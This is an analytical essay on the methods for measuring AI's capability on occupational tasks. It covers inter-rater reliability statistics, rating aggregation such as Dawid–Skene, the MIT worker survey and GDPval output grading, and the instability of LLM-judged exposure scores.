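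The limit on the standard deviation gives a slight clue about whether the reported alpha values come from before or after the reviews. Under one common formula, the limit means that two experts can differ by at most one point. Dₒ then can't exceed 1, and if all the ratings together had a standard deviation of 1.2, alpha after review would be at least 0.65. The reported values are lower, which would suggest that they come from before the reviews. But under the other common formula, two experts can differ by two points, and the reported values could easily come from after the reviews.

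Ranjit and colleagues report an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.634 for workers and 0.629 for developers, using items with at least three ratings. They don't name the form of ICC, so the values could describe either a single rater or the panel average. If they describe a single rater, the panel averages are very reliable, but if they describe the average, individual raters agree much less than the figures suggest. Panel size also matters, and the study had about 3.6 workers per task but 11.5 developers.

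| | Workers | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Reported ICC | 0.634 | 0.629 |
| Reliability of the panel's average, if the ICC is for one rater | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Reliability of one rater, if the ICC is for the panel's average | 0.32 | 0.13 |

So two figures may be nearly identical even when the individual raters behind them differ greatly in reliability. In the last row, a single worker is more than twice as reliable as a single developer. The table's values are approximate because they are based on average panel sizes.

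It is also unclear what the raters agreed on. Ranjit and colleagues calculated the ICC "at the task level" and report a mean, which suggests that they calculated one value for each task and then averaged the values. If so, each value measures agreement across the questions about a single task. Workers answered dozens of questions about each task, including whether it was pointless and whether it mattered to their team. They could all agree that a task mattered and wasn't pointless, and get a high ICC, without agreeing about which tasks mattered most.

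The agreement figures for Ranjit and colleagues' raters (0.63) and WORKBank's experts (0.54 and 0.51) therefore can't be compared directly. The statistics differ, and only WORKBank's experts were mainly judging what AI can do.

WORKBank's workers agreed far less than its experts. Shao and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in workers' desire for automation came from the tasks, after adjusting for characteristics such as age, income and attitudes to AI. The variance between tasks was 0.066 and the remaining variance was 1.254, so the ICC was

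0.066 / (0.066 + 1.254) = 0.05

At that rate, the average rating for a task would need 76 workers to reach a reliability of 0.8. The survey probably had seven or eight per task. Its original 1,678 participants gave 7,016 ratings, and if the 1,500 who remained gave as many ratings per person, each of the 844 tasks had about 7.4 on average. The task averages would then have a reliability of only about 0.28.

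This helps to explain the weak correlation of 0.17 between how much workers wanted a task automated and how capable experts thought AI was. Noise in two sets of ratings multiplies the correlation between them by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are their reliabilities. Here that factor is √(0.28 × 0.70), or 0.44, so without noise the correlation might have been nearly 0.4. The calculation is rough, and 0.4 is still far from a perfect correlation, but much of the apparent mismatch between workers' wishes and AI's abilities may come from having too few workers rate each task.

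Shao and colleagues repeated the analysis on 238 tasks on which workers disagreed less than usual and whose average rating was unusually far from the overall mean. The ICC rose to 0.405, but choosing tasks this way almost guaranteed an increase. More usefully, the share of tasks in each of their four zones hardly changed. For example, tasks that workers want automated and AI can do made up 42% of this subset and 43% of the full set. Ratings can be too noisy to classify a single task and still give a fair estimate of how many tasks fall into each group.

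### More tasks or more raters

The MIT survey, in which experienced workers graded finished AI answers, has only one worker's rating of each answer. Lyu and Thompson used part of its data to estimate how reliable the averages were. They split the workers in each occupation at random into two halves, averaged each half's ratings, and checked whether occupations with a high average in one half also had one in the other. They did this 200 times. The median correlation was 0.049, and since each half contains only half of the workers, they applied Spearman–Brown with k = 2 to estimate the reliability of the full average:

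2 × 0.049 / (1 + 0.049) = 0.093

For tasks, the corrected figure was 0.065. For job families, which are broad groups of occupations, it was 0.731.

A reliability of 0.093 combines disagreement between raters with differences in the work they happened to grade, so it may not mean that workers in the same occupation hardly agree about the quality of AI's work. Suppose one credit analyst gives 8s to AI summaries of annual reports, while another gives 5s to AI recommendations on whether to lend. They may be equally strict, and if they had swapped tasks, the summaries might still have received 8s and the recommendations 5s. But when the split puts the two analysts in different halves, the gap between their scores still lowers the reliability.

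The figure for tasks has the same problem. Each task had at most two sample assignments, and one person graded all the answers to each assignment, so the two halves graded different assignments. Lyu and Thompson say that only repeated ratings of the same response could separate the two sources of variation.

In Lyu and Thompson's test sample, which contained 4,501 of the survey's 45,796 ratings at the time, the averages for single occupations are mostly noise. They calculate that the averages have a reliability of 0.093, so even a perfect measure of how well AI does in each occupation would correlate with them at only about √0.093, or 0.30. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts that ten times as many workers and assignments per occupation would raise the reliability to about 0.5. Averages for job families are much more reliable because each covers roughly 200 ratings of many different tasks.

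Still, having one rater per assignment can be a sensible design. Let T be the variance of the true scores of different assignments, and E the variance of individual ratings around an assignment's true score. If researchers sample m assignments from an occupation and have k different people grade each one, the expected squared error of the occupation's average is

T/m + E/(mk)

Suppose they can afford 60 ratings, T is 1 and E is 3 (invented values):

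| Design | Typical error for one assignment | Typical error for the occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 60 assignments, 1 rater each | 1.73 | 0.26 |
| 20 assignments, 3 raters each | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 6 assignments, 10 raters each | 0.55 | 0.47 |

To estimate an occupation's average, it's best to cover as many assignments as possible and have one person grade each. But a single grade is weak evidence about any particular assignment, because a typical error of 1.73 points could easily make a failure look like a success. Researchers who publish a list of individual tasks that AI can and can't do need several raters for each task.

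The formula assumes that different people grade different assignments. If one strict analyst graded all 60, their strictness would affect every score and wouldn't average out. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) measured this limit on four tests in which language models grade the answers of other models. With a single judge, reliability levelled off between 0.60 and 0.79, however many questions the test had. On three of the four tests, two judges with 30 questions were more reliable than one judge with any number of questions. The same arithmetic applies to human judges.

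The same person usually rates many items and brings the same habits to each. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined how many raters researchers need to compare AI models reliably. For one dataset about chatbot safety, the best number rose from 40 to 100 per item when the analysis accounted for how each rater behaved across items. Task surveys measure something different, so these numbers don't carry over. But researchers who calculate how many raters they need as if every rating were independent will probably recruit too few.

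### Turning several ratings into one

Most surveys take the mean of the ratings, which lets independent errors cancel but can produce a score that no rater gave. When one psychiatrist rates a response 4 and another rates it 2, the mean of 3 matches neither one's standard. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging in such cases is a policy choice because it creates a compromise standard that nobody chose.

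A majority vote never produces a compromise rating that no rater gave, and it suits yes-or-no questions. On a five-level scale, though, three raters may well choose three different levels, leaving no majority. The result also doesn't show how close the vote was, so researchers should publish the count as well.

Raters can also discuss their differences, as in the Delphi method. Jafari and colleagues doubt that further discussion would have helped the psychiatrists. It might have led them to conform, and agreement would have required at least one of them to give up a defensible view. Discussion is more useful when raters have been picturing different versions of the task, which a brief conversation can reveal.

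Some statistical methods give more weight to raters who seem more reliable. The classic one, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, needs no answer key. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of videos labelled for how bored or engaged people look, describes the steps:

1. Use everyone's labels to estimate the most likely correct label for each item.
2. Treat those labels as correct and calculate each rater's error rates.
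3. Estimate the correct labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

The error rates are specific to each label, so a rater's rare "no" can count for more than their habitual "yes".

*Independent Bayesian Classifier Combination* is based on the same idea but starts with assumptions about how raters typically behave. Duckworth and colleagues used it for their 2019 experts, and Frühwirt and Duckworth used it for the healthcare practitioners.

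Such weighting can help a lot when raters make different mistakes. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared methods on simulated labels, where the right answers are known. With three labels per item from a pool of five expert and seven mediocre raters, majority voting was right 85.4% of the time and Dawid–Skene 88.7%. When raters made more mistakes on one kind of item than on the other, majority voting was right 79.4% of the time and Dawid–Skene 88.1%. A simpler method that gave each rater a single weight did no better than majority voting in either case.

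However, the method needs enough answers from each rater to estimate their error rates, which on a four-point scale means 12 separate probabilities per person. The 2019 experts gave only about 30 ratings each, and the workers in Ranjit and colleagues' survey rated only about three tasks each. With so few ratings per person, a plain average is probably safer.

### When weighting rewards a shared mistake

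Dawid–Skene scores raters by how well they agree with their peers, which *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls "a popularity contest for labels". It also assumes that, for a given true label, raters make their mistakes independently. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) writes this out for two raters, multiplying the probabilities of their individual answers to get the probability of the pair. If raters share a misconception, their mistakes are not independent, and the method can score them as skilled because they agree.

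Suppose three developers and two credit analysts say whether AI can do each of ten lending tasks. Four of the tasks look like arithmetic but depend on judging whether a borrower's explanation is believable. AI fails at these four, but all three developers say it can do them.

| Number of tasks | Three developers | Two analysts | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | No | No |
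| 4 | Yes | No | No |

Majority voting gets the last four tasks wrong, three votes to two. Dawid–Skene starts from the majority labels and estimates each rater's error rates by comparing their answers with those labels. The developers therefore appear to have made no mistakes, and the analysts to have missed four of the seven tasks labeled as ones AI can do. Using these error rates raises the probability the method assigns to the wrong answers, so repeating the steps doesn't correct them.

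The damage then spreads to tasks on which a simple vote would have been right. On an eleventh task that AI can't do, suppose that only one developer answers and says yes, while both analysts say no. A majority vote gives the correct answer. For Dawid–Skene, take 0.7 as the prior chance of "yes", since seven of the ten tasks got that label, and add one to each count so that no probability is zero. The weights of the two answers are then:

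- Yes: 0.7 × 8/9 × (5/9)² ≈ 0.192
- No: 0.3 × 1/5 × (4/5)² ≈ 0.038

The fractions are the chances that the developer says yes and that each analyst says no, first if the true answer is yes and then if it is no. The method puts the probability that AI can do the task at 0.192 / (0.192 + 0.038), or about 83%. It gives more weight to one developer than to two analysts because the developer belongs to the group that won the earlier votes.

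Adding more developers like these would only raise the method's confidence, but some answers from outside the panel could correct its errors. The study of GitHub repositories, for instance, started the procedure from 400 labels that people had checked, rather than relying only on agreement between its two raters, both language models. For the lending tasks, researchers could have an AI system attempt the first ten and record which ones it can do. If the error rates are based on those results, the same calculation gives "yes" a probability of about 3% for the eleventh task.

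## Grading finished AI work instead of predicting

Output ratings divide the work of evaluating AI between people with different knowledge. For a lending task, people who know AI choose a system, give it tools and files, and write its instructions. People who know lending then grade the result, and they don't have to know that an AI produced it.

When raters grade finished work, a credit analyst doesn't have to guess how an AI system would handle messy accounts, and an AI specialist doesn't have to guess what a loan committee would accept. But someone has to write the assignment, because a one-line task statement isn't enough to work from. A loan assignment, for example, needs a borrower with accounts and a reason for wanting the money. A language model wrote the assignments in the survey by Mertens and colleagues at MIT, while experienced professionals wrote them for *GDPval*.

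### The MIT worker survey

Mertens and colleagues started from the 11,768 O*NET tasks on which GPT-4 had predicted that a language model would save some time. For each task, they had GPT-5 write six sample assignments of about 150 words or less. GPT-5 then checked whether each assignment represented a meaningful part of the task, needed only a written answer and contained all the necessary information. If an assignment failed, GPT-5 wrote another, up to ten times per task. The researchers dropped the 232 tasks that still had too few usable assignments.

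One of the shorter examples from Mertens and colleagues is for restaurant staff. The payment system goes down at 5:45 p.m., and a server has to write three checks by hand for a table of five. Appetizers are half price before six, the nachos are free, one guest has a gift card, and food and alcohol are taxed at different rates. A longer example involves preparing a presentation on a delayed software project and includes two conflicting figures for how much of the work is finished.

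The researchers used 41 AI models released between June 2023 and August 2025 for the survey, and gave all of them the same prompt and default settings. Five models answered each assignment, in no more than 700 words each.

The graders were US residents on Prolific who reported at least six months' experience in the occupation. They first judged whether the assignment was realistic and representative of the task. If a participant said no, the researchers removed the assignment for everyone and offered a new one. The participant then graded the five answers on the nine-point scale of what a manager would accept. The researchers didn't tell participants that AI had written the answers, which should have kept people who distrust AI from marking them down on principle, though some participants probably guessed.

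The first wave ran from September 2025 to July 2026 and produced 60,845 ratings of answers to 12,078 assignments. Workers rated 60% of the answers as acceptable without edits, and the share varied between job families:

| Job family | Ratings | Acceptable without edits | Average time a person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 920 | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |
| Healthcare support | 1,060 | 68.0% | 1.3 hours |
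| Office and administrative support | 5,680 | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Business and financial operations | 5,925 | 55.6% | 13.7 hours |
| Computer and mathematical | 5,755 | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Legal | 600 | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

The survey covers only the part of a mechanic's work that ends in text, such as explaining a fault to a customer, so the 69% doesn't include repairing the engine. This may be why AI did better at a mechanic's work than at a programmer's.

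Workers in different fields may also have different standards. Lawyers might reject a memo that serves its purpose as well as a repair note that mechanics would accept. To tell whether a lower grade reflects a stricter grader or worse work, researchers would need the same people to grade both, and few people know both jobs.

The figures for the smaller job families are still imprecise. In the March 2026 version of the paper, which used 17,205 ratings, Mertens and colleagues reported 47% for legal work and 73% for installation and repair. The installation and repair figure came from 120 ratings, or about 24 assignments with five answers each. With more data, the gap between the two shrank from 26 percentage points to 19.

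The overall 60% also averages over models as weak as Llama 2 7B and as strong as GPT-5, so it understates what the best AI can do. Among tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models succeeded at about 60% in mid-2024 and more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the failure rate has kept halving about every two and a half years, the best models should now succeed at nearly 80% of such tasks. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% for most of the tasks by 2030. They regard this as an upper bound, since the growth in computing power behind recent progress may slow.

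### Long tasks and short ones

The survey's main question was how AI's success depends on the length of the task. Mertens and colleagues describe two possible patterns: a *crashing wave*, where AI goes quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a certain length, and a *rising tide*, where it improves at short and long tasks together. They found a rising tide, with newer frontier models beating older ones by about the same amount whether a task took minutes or days.

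At an average success rate of 60%, making a task ten times as long lowered the rate by only 6.6 percentage points. Earlier METR research, mainly on programming and research tasks, found a much stronger effect, which would lower the rate from 60% to about 34%. Mertens and colleagues calculate that errors in workers' estimates of task length are unlikely to explain the difference, because the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5. They think the kind of work more likely explains it, since the METR tasks were more like puzzles with a definite solution.

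Graders may also miss more mistakes in longer work, which would make AI seem better at long tasks than it is and make length seem to matter less. A worker can check every line of an answer to a five-minute task, but probably not every claim in a plan that would take a week to prepare. The 700-word limit could have the opposite effect, as Mertens and colleagues point out, because long tasks may need long answers. To find out how much graders miss, researchers could have a second group of workers do some of the long assignments themselves before grading the AI's answers.

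### Comparing AI's work with a professional's

OpenAI was much more selective in choosing the professionals who wrote the tasks for *GDPval*. They needed at least four years' experience in their occupation and averaged 14. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Such screening limits how much work a test can cover. *GDPval* has 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations, while the MIT survey covers nearly every occupation in the United States.

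The professionals based the tasks on work they had done themselves, and supplied both the request and the finished product. Many tasks come with spreadsheets, drawings or other files. On average, five people reviewed each task before OpenAI accepted it. For the 220 tasks it published, OpenAI recruited more experts to compare unlabeled work from the AI and the professional. For the main results, each model did every task three times and three people graded each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task for each model. In the MIT survey, only one worker graded each answer.

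Graders saw the work without labels, but they could sometimes tell which work came from an AI. OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. The researchers left these clues in because they didn't want to alter the models' output. An expert who disliked AI or admired a particular model could therefore still have favoured one side.

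The 71% agreement between graders counts a tie against a win or a loss as half agreement. Chance alone produces a lot of agreement when one side usually wins. GPT-4o, the weakest model in the paper's cost analysis, won 12.5% of its comparisons. Two graders who picked its work at random at that rate, ignoring ties, would agree

0.125² + 0.875² ≈ 0.78

or 78% of the time. *GDPval* reports that agreement was highest for weaker models and explains that their work is easier to tell from a professional's. Some of that extra agreement would have occurred by chance.

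Scores have risen quickly since the first results:

| Model | Published | AI's work as good or better |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | October 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

The December figure comes from Fortune (2025), and the April figures come from the table OpenAI published with GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, so the best models have probably passed 85%. The measure counts ties as successes, so a score of 84.9% means that the professional's work won 15.1% of the comparisons. The AI's work may have won far fewer than 84.9%.

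OpenAI still uses the test. *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), which the company published on December 2, links larger gains on the test to faster growth in businesses' use of its strongest models. The correlation across 19 kinds of department was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). If graders' opinions were unrelated to what people find useful at work, we would expect no link. But with only 19 departments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the link could be due to chance.

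### Worse than a professional's, but usable

An AI's work can lose to an experienced professional's and still be good enough. OpenAI asked new experts how bad GPT-5's work was on a set of tasks where it had lost. Their most common answer was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", meaning that using the work would be harmful or dangerously wrong. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5 should have won.

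So about 71% of the ratings described GPT-5's losing work as acceptable or better. If it was successful in 39% of comparisons, as the paper's cost analysis assumes, and 71% of the rest was usable, then about 82% of its work was usable:

0.39 + 0.61 × 0.71 ≈ 0.82

This figure is rough, but it shows how much the choice of comparison matters. A researcher who wants to know whether AI can do a task to an acceptable standard would badly underestimate GPT-5 by quoting 39%. The comparison can also overestimate AI, since the professional's work may be poor and AI could beat it without meeting an acceptable standard.

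*GDPval* also uses the grades to estimate how much time AI could save. Suppose a professional has the AI do a task once, reviews the result, and does the whole task again by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the time the AI takes, R is the time to review its work, H is the time the professional needs to do the task alone, and w is the chance that the AI's work is good enough. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, so with w at 0.39 the expected time is about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. With GPT-4o it would be about 464 minutes, longer than doing the task without AI. For a model as fast as GPT-5, the approach saves time only if w is above (4.5 + 109) / 404, or 28%.

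Using GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% as w and keeping the other values the same reduces the expected time to about 175 minutes, a saving of 57%. Review then takes up most of that time. The calculation assumes that a tie is good enough and that a failed attempt is useless, although a professional would often correct a draft instead of starting again. It also leaves out the consequences of serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

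People who guess at time savings have to estimate all of these quantities. Here the graders' judgments give w, and the time they spend grading gives R. But nobody timed professionals using AI in this way, and H is the professionals' own estimate, which other experts reviewed. In the METR trial, experienced developers thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, which is a good reason to test such calculations by timing people as they work.

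### The assignment and the set-up

A model's grade also depends on how it is prompted and run. OpenAI found that GPT-5 often lost because of obvious formatting errors, such as black squares in more than half of its PDFs. The researchers wrote a new prompt telling it to convert its files to images and inspect them before finishing. They also had it do each task four times and used another copy of GPT-5 to pick the best attempt. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the new prompt raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points.

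The experts who graded the files with black squares were right to mark them down, but a grader can't be expected to know that a few lines of instructions would have fixed the problem. Similarly, a credit analyst can say that the model misread a balance sheet, but someone who knows AI has to find out whether the model can't read balance sheets or the scan was too faint. If nobody checks, the study may report a lack of ability when the fault was in the set-up.

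The MIT survey's single prompt makes comparisons between models fairer, because no model gets more help than another. It is less suitable for measuring what AI can do, since a business that relied on a model for loan reports would spend some time improving its instructions. The models also had to answer in text, so the survey didn't test what they could do with a spreadsheet program. For both reasons, its grades may underestimate what the same models could do with a better set-up.

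Allowing unlimited improvements would cause the opposite problem, because specialists could keep adjusting the system until it did well on those particular tasks. They could instead practise on one set of loan files, stop changing the set-up, and then have analysts grade the system's work on another set. The choice of specialists also matters. OpenAI chose the set-up for both its own models and its competitors', and could have taken more care over its own. The first results show no clear sign of this. OpenAI ran Claude through its regular app so that the model could use a new feature for creating files, and Claude came first.

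The assignment can also make the work easier than it is in real life. Like the MIT survey, *GDPval* supplies the information needed for each task. It also leaves out tasks that require talking to other people, using a company's own software or knowing a lot that nobody has written down. When OpenAI cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, omitting details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out what was missing.

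Another weakness of the MIT assignments is that GPT-5 invented their facts. Workers could reject unrealistic scenarios, but a realistic scenario can still be tidier than most real cases. For example, a model may tend to invent a borrower whose problems are all stated in the description. GPT-5 was also one of the 41 models that answered the assignments, and it may have been better at the kind of problems it writes. *GDPval*'s tasks avoid this weakness because they come from real work, although the professionals still had to turn that work into self-contained requests.

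### Mistakes graders miss

The restaurant assignment shows how easily a wrong answer can look right. One of the three checks is for a burger at $14, pasta at $16, two cocktails at $11 each and half of a $12 plate of calamari, which comes to $3 after the half-price discount. With 8% tax on the food and 10% on the alcohol, the total is $59.84. An AI that forgot the discount would write $63.08, and the check would look just as professional. An experienced server would notice the error only by redoing the sum or looking closely at the calamari charge.

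In the MIT survey, the same worker graded five answers to each assignment, so a total that differed from the others might have led the worker to check it. This doesn't help when all five answers contain the same mistake. *GDPval*'s graders could compare the AI's work with a professional's, which should make mistakes easier to find. They spent an average of 109 minutes grading work that would have taken them nearly seven hours to do, so they can't have redone it all. They probably missed some wrong figures, in the professionals' work as well as in the AI's.

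When most graders miss a wrong figure, their grades share a bias in the AI's favour. A study could measure this by planting mistakes in some answers and counting how many the graders catch.

Graders may also reward polish. In the first *GDPval* results, Claude Opus 4.1 won overall and did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Good layout is part of good work, and a client may not read a report that looks careless. But a grader can see in seconds that a table is attractive and needs much longer to check its numbers, so a grader in a hurry will probably give appearance too much weight.

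One of Lyu and Thompson's results from the MIT ratings fits this worry. They trained a simple program to predict workers' scores from the words in an answer, without the assignment or the occupation. When a worker had scored two answers to the same assignment differently, the program picked the higher-scored one 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The program had no way to check whether an answer was correct, but it could still be picking up real quality. Lyu and Thompson point out that an answer's words may reveal which model wrote it, and better models tend to write better answers.

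### Testing predictions against grades

Grading finished AI work could also show who best predicts what AI can do. Before an AI system attempts a set of tasks, researchers would ask domain workers and AI specialists how many of its answers will be acceptable. Workers who made no predictions would then grade the answers, because forecasters might grade to match their own forecasts.

Neither the MIT survey nor *GDPval* was set up to do this. The MIT researchers started with GPT-4's estimates of how much time AI would save on every O*NET task, but they tested only the tasks that GPT-4 expected to suit a language model. We therefore can't tell from the grades how often GPT-4 was wrong about the 7,018 tasks it ruled out. Testing a random sample of even 200 of those whose output is text would have given some idea.

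WORKBank has ratings from workers and AI experts on 844 O*NET tasks, collected in early 2025, and Mertens and colleagues have grades for 6,648 O*NET tasks. A researcher could also take the tasks that appear in both datasets and check whether the workers' or the experts' ratings were closer to the grades.

The comparison would be weak for single tasks. With Lyu and Thompson's reliability estimate of 0.065, even perfect predictions would correlate with the grades at only about √0.065, or 0.25. If the experts' ratings correlated with AI's true performance at 0.6 and the workers' at 0.3, their correlations with the grades would be about 0.15 and 0.08. With 400 shared tasks, each correlation would have a standard error of about 0.05, so a gap of that size could easily arise by chance, and a real one could fail to appear in the data.

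The two studies also covered different technology. WORKBank's experts rated AI agents, which can use software, while the MIT survey tested models that could only write an answer. An expert who said an agent could schedule a tax preparer's appointments may have been right, even if a worker later gave a text-only model's attempt a low grade.

A new study could avoid both problems with far fewer tasks. For example, it could describe one AI agent to 50 credit analysts and 50 AI specialists, and ask each of them to predict its results on 30 kinds of lending work. The agent would then handle 20 cases of each kind, and three other analysts would grade each result. That makes 1,800 grades, about 3% of the number in the MIT survey.

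## Language models in place of human raters

If three analysts each grade the results of 20 cases, one lending task needs 60 grades. Doing the same for all 18,838 task statements in O*NET would take about 1.1 million grades, from people who between them know more than 900 occupations. Predictions take less work to collect, but Ranjit and colleagues still found enough workers for only 171 of the 10,131 tasks they wanted to cover. They had a language model, GPT-4o, rate the full set.

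Researchers call a language model that takes the place of a human rater an *LLM judge*. It can rate a task from its description, sometimes while playing the role of a worker or a developer, or it can grade an answer that an AI system has written. A model may be good at one and bad at the other. To imitate a credit analyst's opinion of a task, it can draw on plenty of text about what credit analysts tend to say, but to grade a loan report, it has to detect errors such as a conclusion that the cash-flow figures don't support.

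### Simulated workers and developers

Ranjit and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to answer their survey as a worker or a developer would. To test it, they added its ratings to those of the people who had rated the same 171 tasks, treating it as one more rater, and recalculated the intraclass correlation. They then repeated this with GPT-4o's ratings shuffled across tasks.

| | Workers | Developers |
|---|---|---|
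| Agreement among people | 0.634 | 0.629 |
| Agreement with GPT-4o added | 0.742 | 0.673 |
| Gain from GPT-4o | 0.108 | 0.044 |
| Gain from GPT-4o's shuffled ratings | 0.079 | 0.016 |

Shuffled ratings alone produced nearly three-quarters of the gain for workers and over a third of the gain for developers. The remaining gain, about 0.03 for each group, depends on GPT-4o's ratings of particular tasks and is statistically reliable but small.

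Shuffled ratings raise agreement, probably because they still match people's ratings on which questions tend to get high scores, which takes no knowledge of the particular tasks. Ratings that had nothing in common with people's should lower agreement.

GPT-4o's ratings differed from a worker's by an average of 1.10 points on the five-point scale, while two workers differed from each other by about 1.02. This comparison favours any rater who stays near the middle of the scale, so the similar figures are weak evidence that the model is almost as good as another worker. If two workers answer 2 and 4, they are two points apart, but a model that answers 3 is only one point from each.

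One of the paper's main findings also depends on the simulated workers. Using GPT-4o's ratings, Ranjit and colleagues found that tasks exposed to AI tend to call for creativity. When they repeated the analysis with people's own ratings, the results matched on six of seven differences between exposed and less exposed tasks, but not on whether a task requires novel ideas or creativity. With only 171 tasks, the analysis may have missed a real difference, or GPT-4o may have overstated it.

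The survey asked how meaningful tasks are and what traits an AI system should have, so even a perfect match wouldn't show that GPT-4o can imitate people's judgements of what AI can do. GPT-4o also simulated both the workers and the developers. If it played a cautious credit analyst and an optimistic programmer, the gap between them would reflect how the two groups are described in its training data, and real analysts and programmers might differ much less.

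### When models rate exposure themselves

More often, researchers ask a model directly, without role-play, how exposed a task is to AI, as *GPTs are GPTs* did with GPT-4. The ratings depend heavily on the model. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) gave different models the same instructions and tasks and found that average exposure varied by a factor of 3.6. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports the range as 14% to 51%. The share of occupations at high risk ranged from 3% to 51%, and Claude 4.5 ranked accountants as highly exposed while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower. In one analysis of employment by county, switching models turned a significant negative effect of AI exposure into an insignificant positive one.

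In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) had nine models rate 44 general work activities in each of 25 groups of British occupations. They combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 1 for each worker's job. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% with one model to 38% with another. Average scores varied much less, from 0.29 to 0.46. If many jobs score a little under 0.5, a model that gives slightly higher ratings will put many more jobs above 0.5.

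The models agreed much better about order, with correlations between their rankings of 0.74 to 0.92. Henseke and colleagues also measured how reliably a single rating reproduces the order of the activities when one thing changes:

| What changes between ratings | Reliability of one rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing (Gemini 1.5 Pro run again) | 0.962 |
| Nothing (GPT-4o run again) | 0.891 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.845 |
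| Version of OpenAI's model | 0.841 |
| Version of Google's model | 0.745 |
| Company that made the model | 0.756 |

Running the same model several times shows little about how much the result depends on the choice of model. Updating to a new version from the same company may change the ranking as much as switching companies. Average scores can also differ between related models. In *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026), two Claude models' scores for 3,666 tasks had a correlation of 0.76, but one model scored the tasks 8.6 points higher on average.

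According to Northwestern University, Yin said that the models' rankings barely correlate, but Henseke and colleagues found high correlations. The form of the question may explain part of the difference. Henseke and colleagues asked for the probability of each of four levels of exposure. When they tried the older instructions, which ask for a single category, the model's ratings correlated at only 0.57 with its earlier ones, which is lower than the correlation between any two of the nine models.

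Some of the agreement also comes from how easy it is to tell physical work from other work. All nine models put physical strength and stamina at the bottom of the 44 activities, as almost anyone would. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used three models to score how well tasks suit reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards. The models first ruled out about 43% of tasks as physically infeasible. Across occupations, the scores correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with those from *GPTs are GPTs*, but at only 0.38 to 0.43 when the infeasible tasks were left out. The two sets of scores measure different things, so some of the drop is to be expected. Still, models may agree that credit analysis is more exposed than welding but disagree about which of two lending tasks is more exposed.

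Averaging over several models reduces some of these errors. Henseke and colleagues found that averaging all nine models raises reliability from 0.75 to 0.96. But as with human raters, averaging doesn't remove a shared bias, and we can't tell from the ratings whether there is one. The models may well share a bias, because they have all learned from the same public discussion of which jobs AI will affect.

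Yin and her co-authors call the whole approach circular because it uses AI to measure what AI can do. That is a good reason not to accept agreement between models as validation, but it doesn't show that the ratings are wrong. They could still prove accurate when compared with finished work.

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, try to make ratings depend less on the model's priors. For each task, they give the model information about the occupation and relevant news articles and research abstracts about what AI can do. Raising the model's randomness setting from 0 to 1 changed more than 20% of the labels without this material, but fewer than 1.6% with it. Where the two methods gave different labels, both human and model judges chose the evidence-based one in over 72% of cases.

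The labels may be more stable simply because the model reads the same articles each time. If the articles exaggerate what AI can do, every run will tend to repeat the exaggeration. The model judges also saw the reasons given for each label, and a reason that cites evidence can look more convincing even when the label is wrong.

### Model ratings checked against people

For *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 2.7 million tasks from UK Civil Service job advertisements by the share of each task's content that current AI could perform. The models agreed moderately on the scores (an intraclass correlation of 0.687) and somewhat more on the order of the tasks. They disagreed most about junior clerical work, where about half scored a task near zero and the rest scored it highly. Their explanations showed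 that they had interpreted the instructions differently, usually disagreeing about whether the task needed a person to be physically present.

Fifteen reviewers then scored 71 of the tasks. The average of the eight models correlated at 0.894 with the average of the reviewers, although individual reviewers agreed poorly with one another (an alpha of 0.361). Ledingham and colleagues also randomly split the reviewers into groups of eight and seven 500 times. The group of eight predicted the other group's average with a correlation of 0.89, and the eight models did nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.87.

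But the reviewers specialised in building and evaluating AI tools for the Civil Service. The check shows that models can reproduce the opinions of AI specialists, including any bias those specialists share. The clerks and caseworkers who do the tasks might have given quite different scores.

Even a good match with human raters goes out of date, because scores change between model versions. When Ledingham and colleagues rescored some of the tasks with older versions of two of the models, the scores were about 0.1 lower, a large difference given that the average job scored 0.39. Scores also depend on the instructions. In an earlier trial with Claude Sonnet 4.6, removing the numerical bands from the scale lowered scores by 13% on average.

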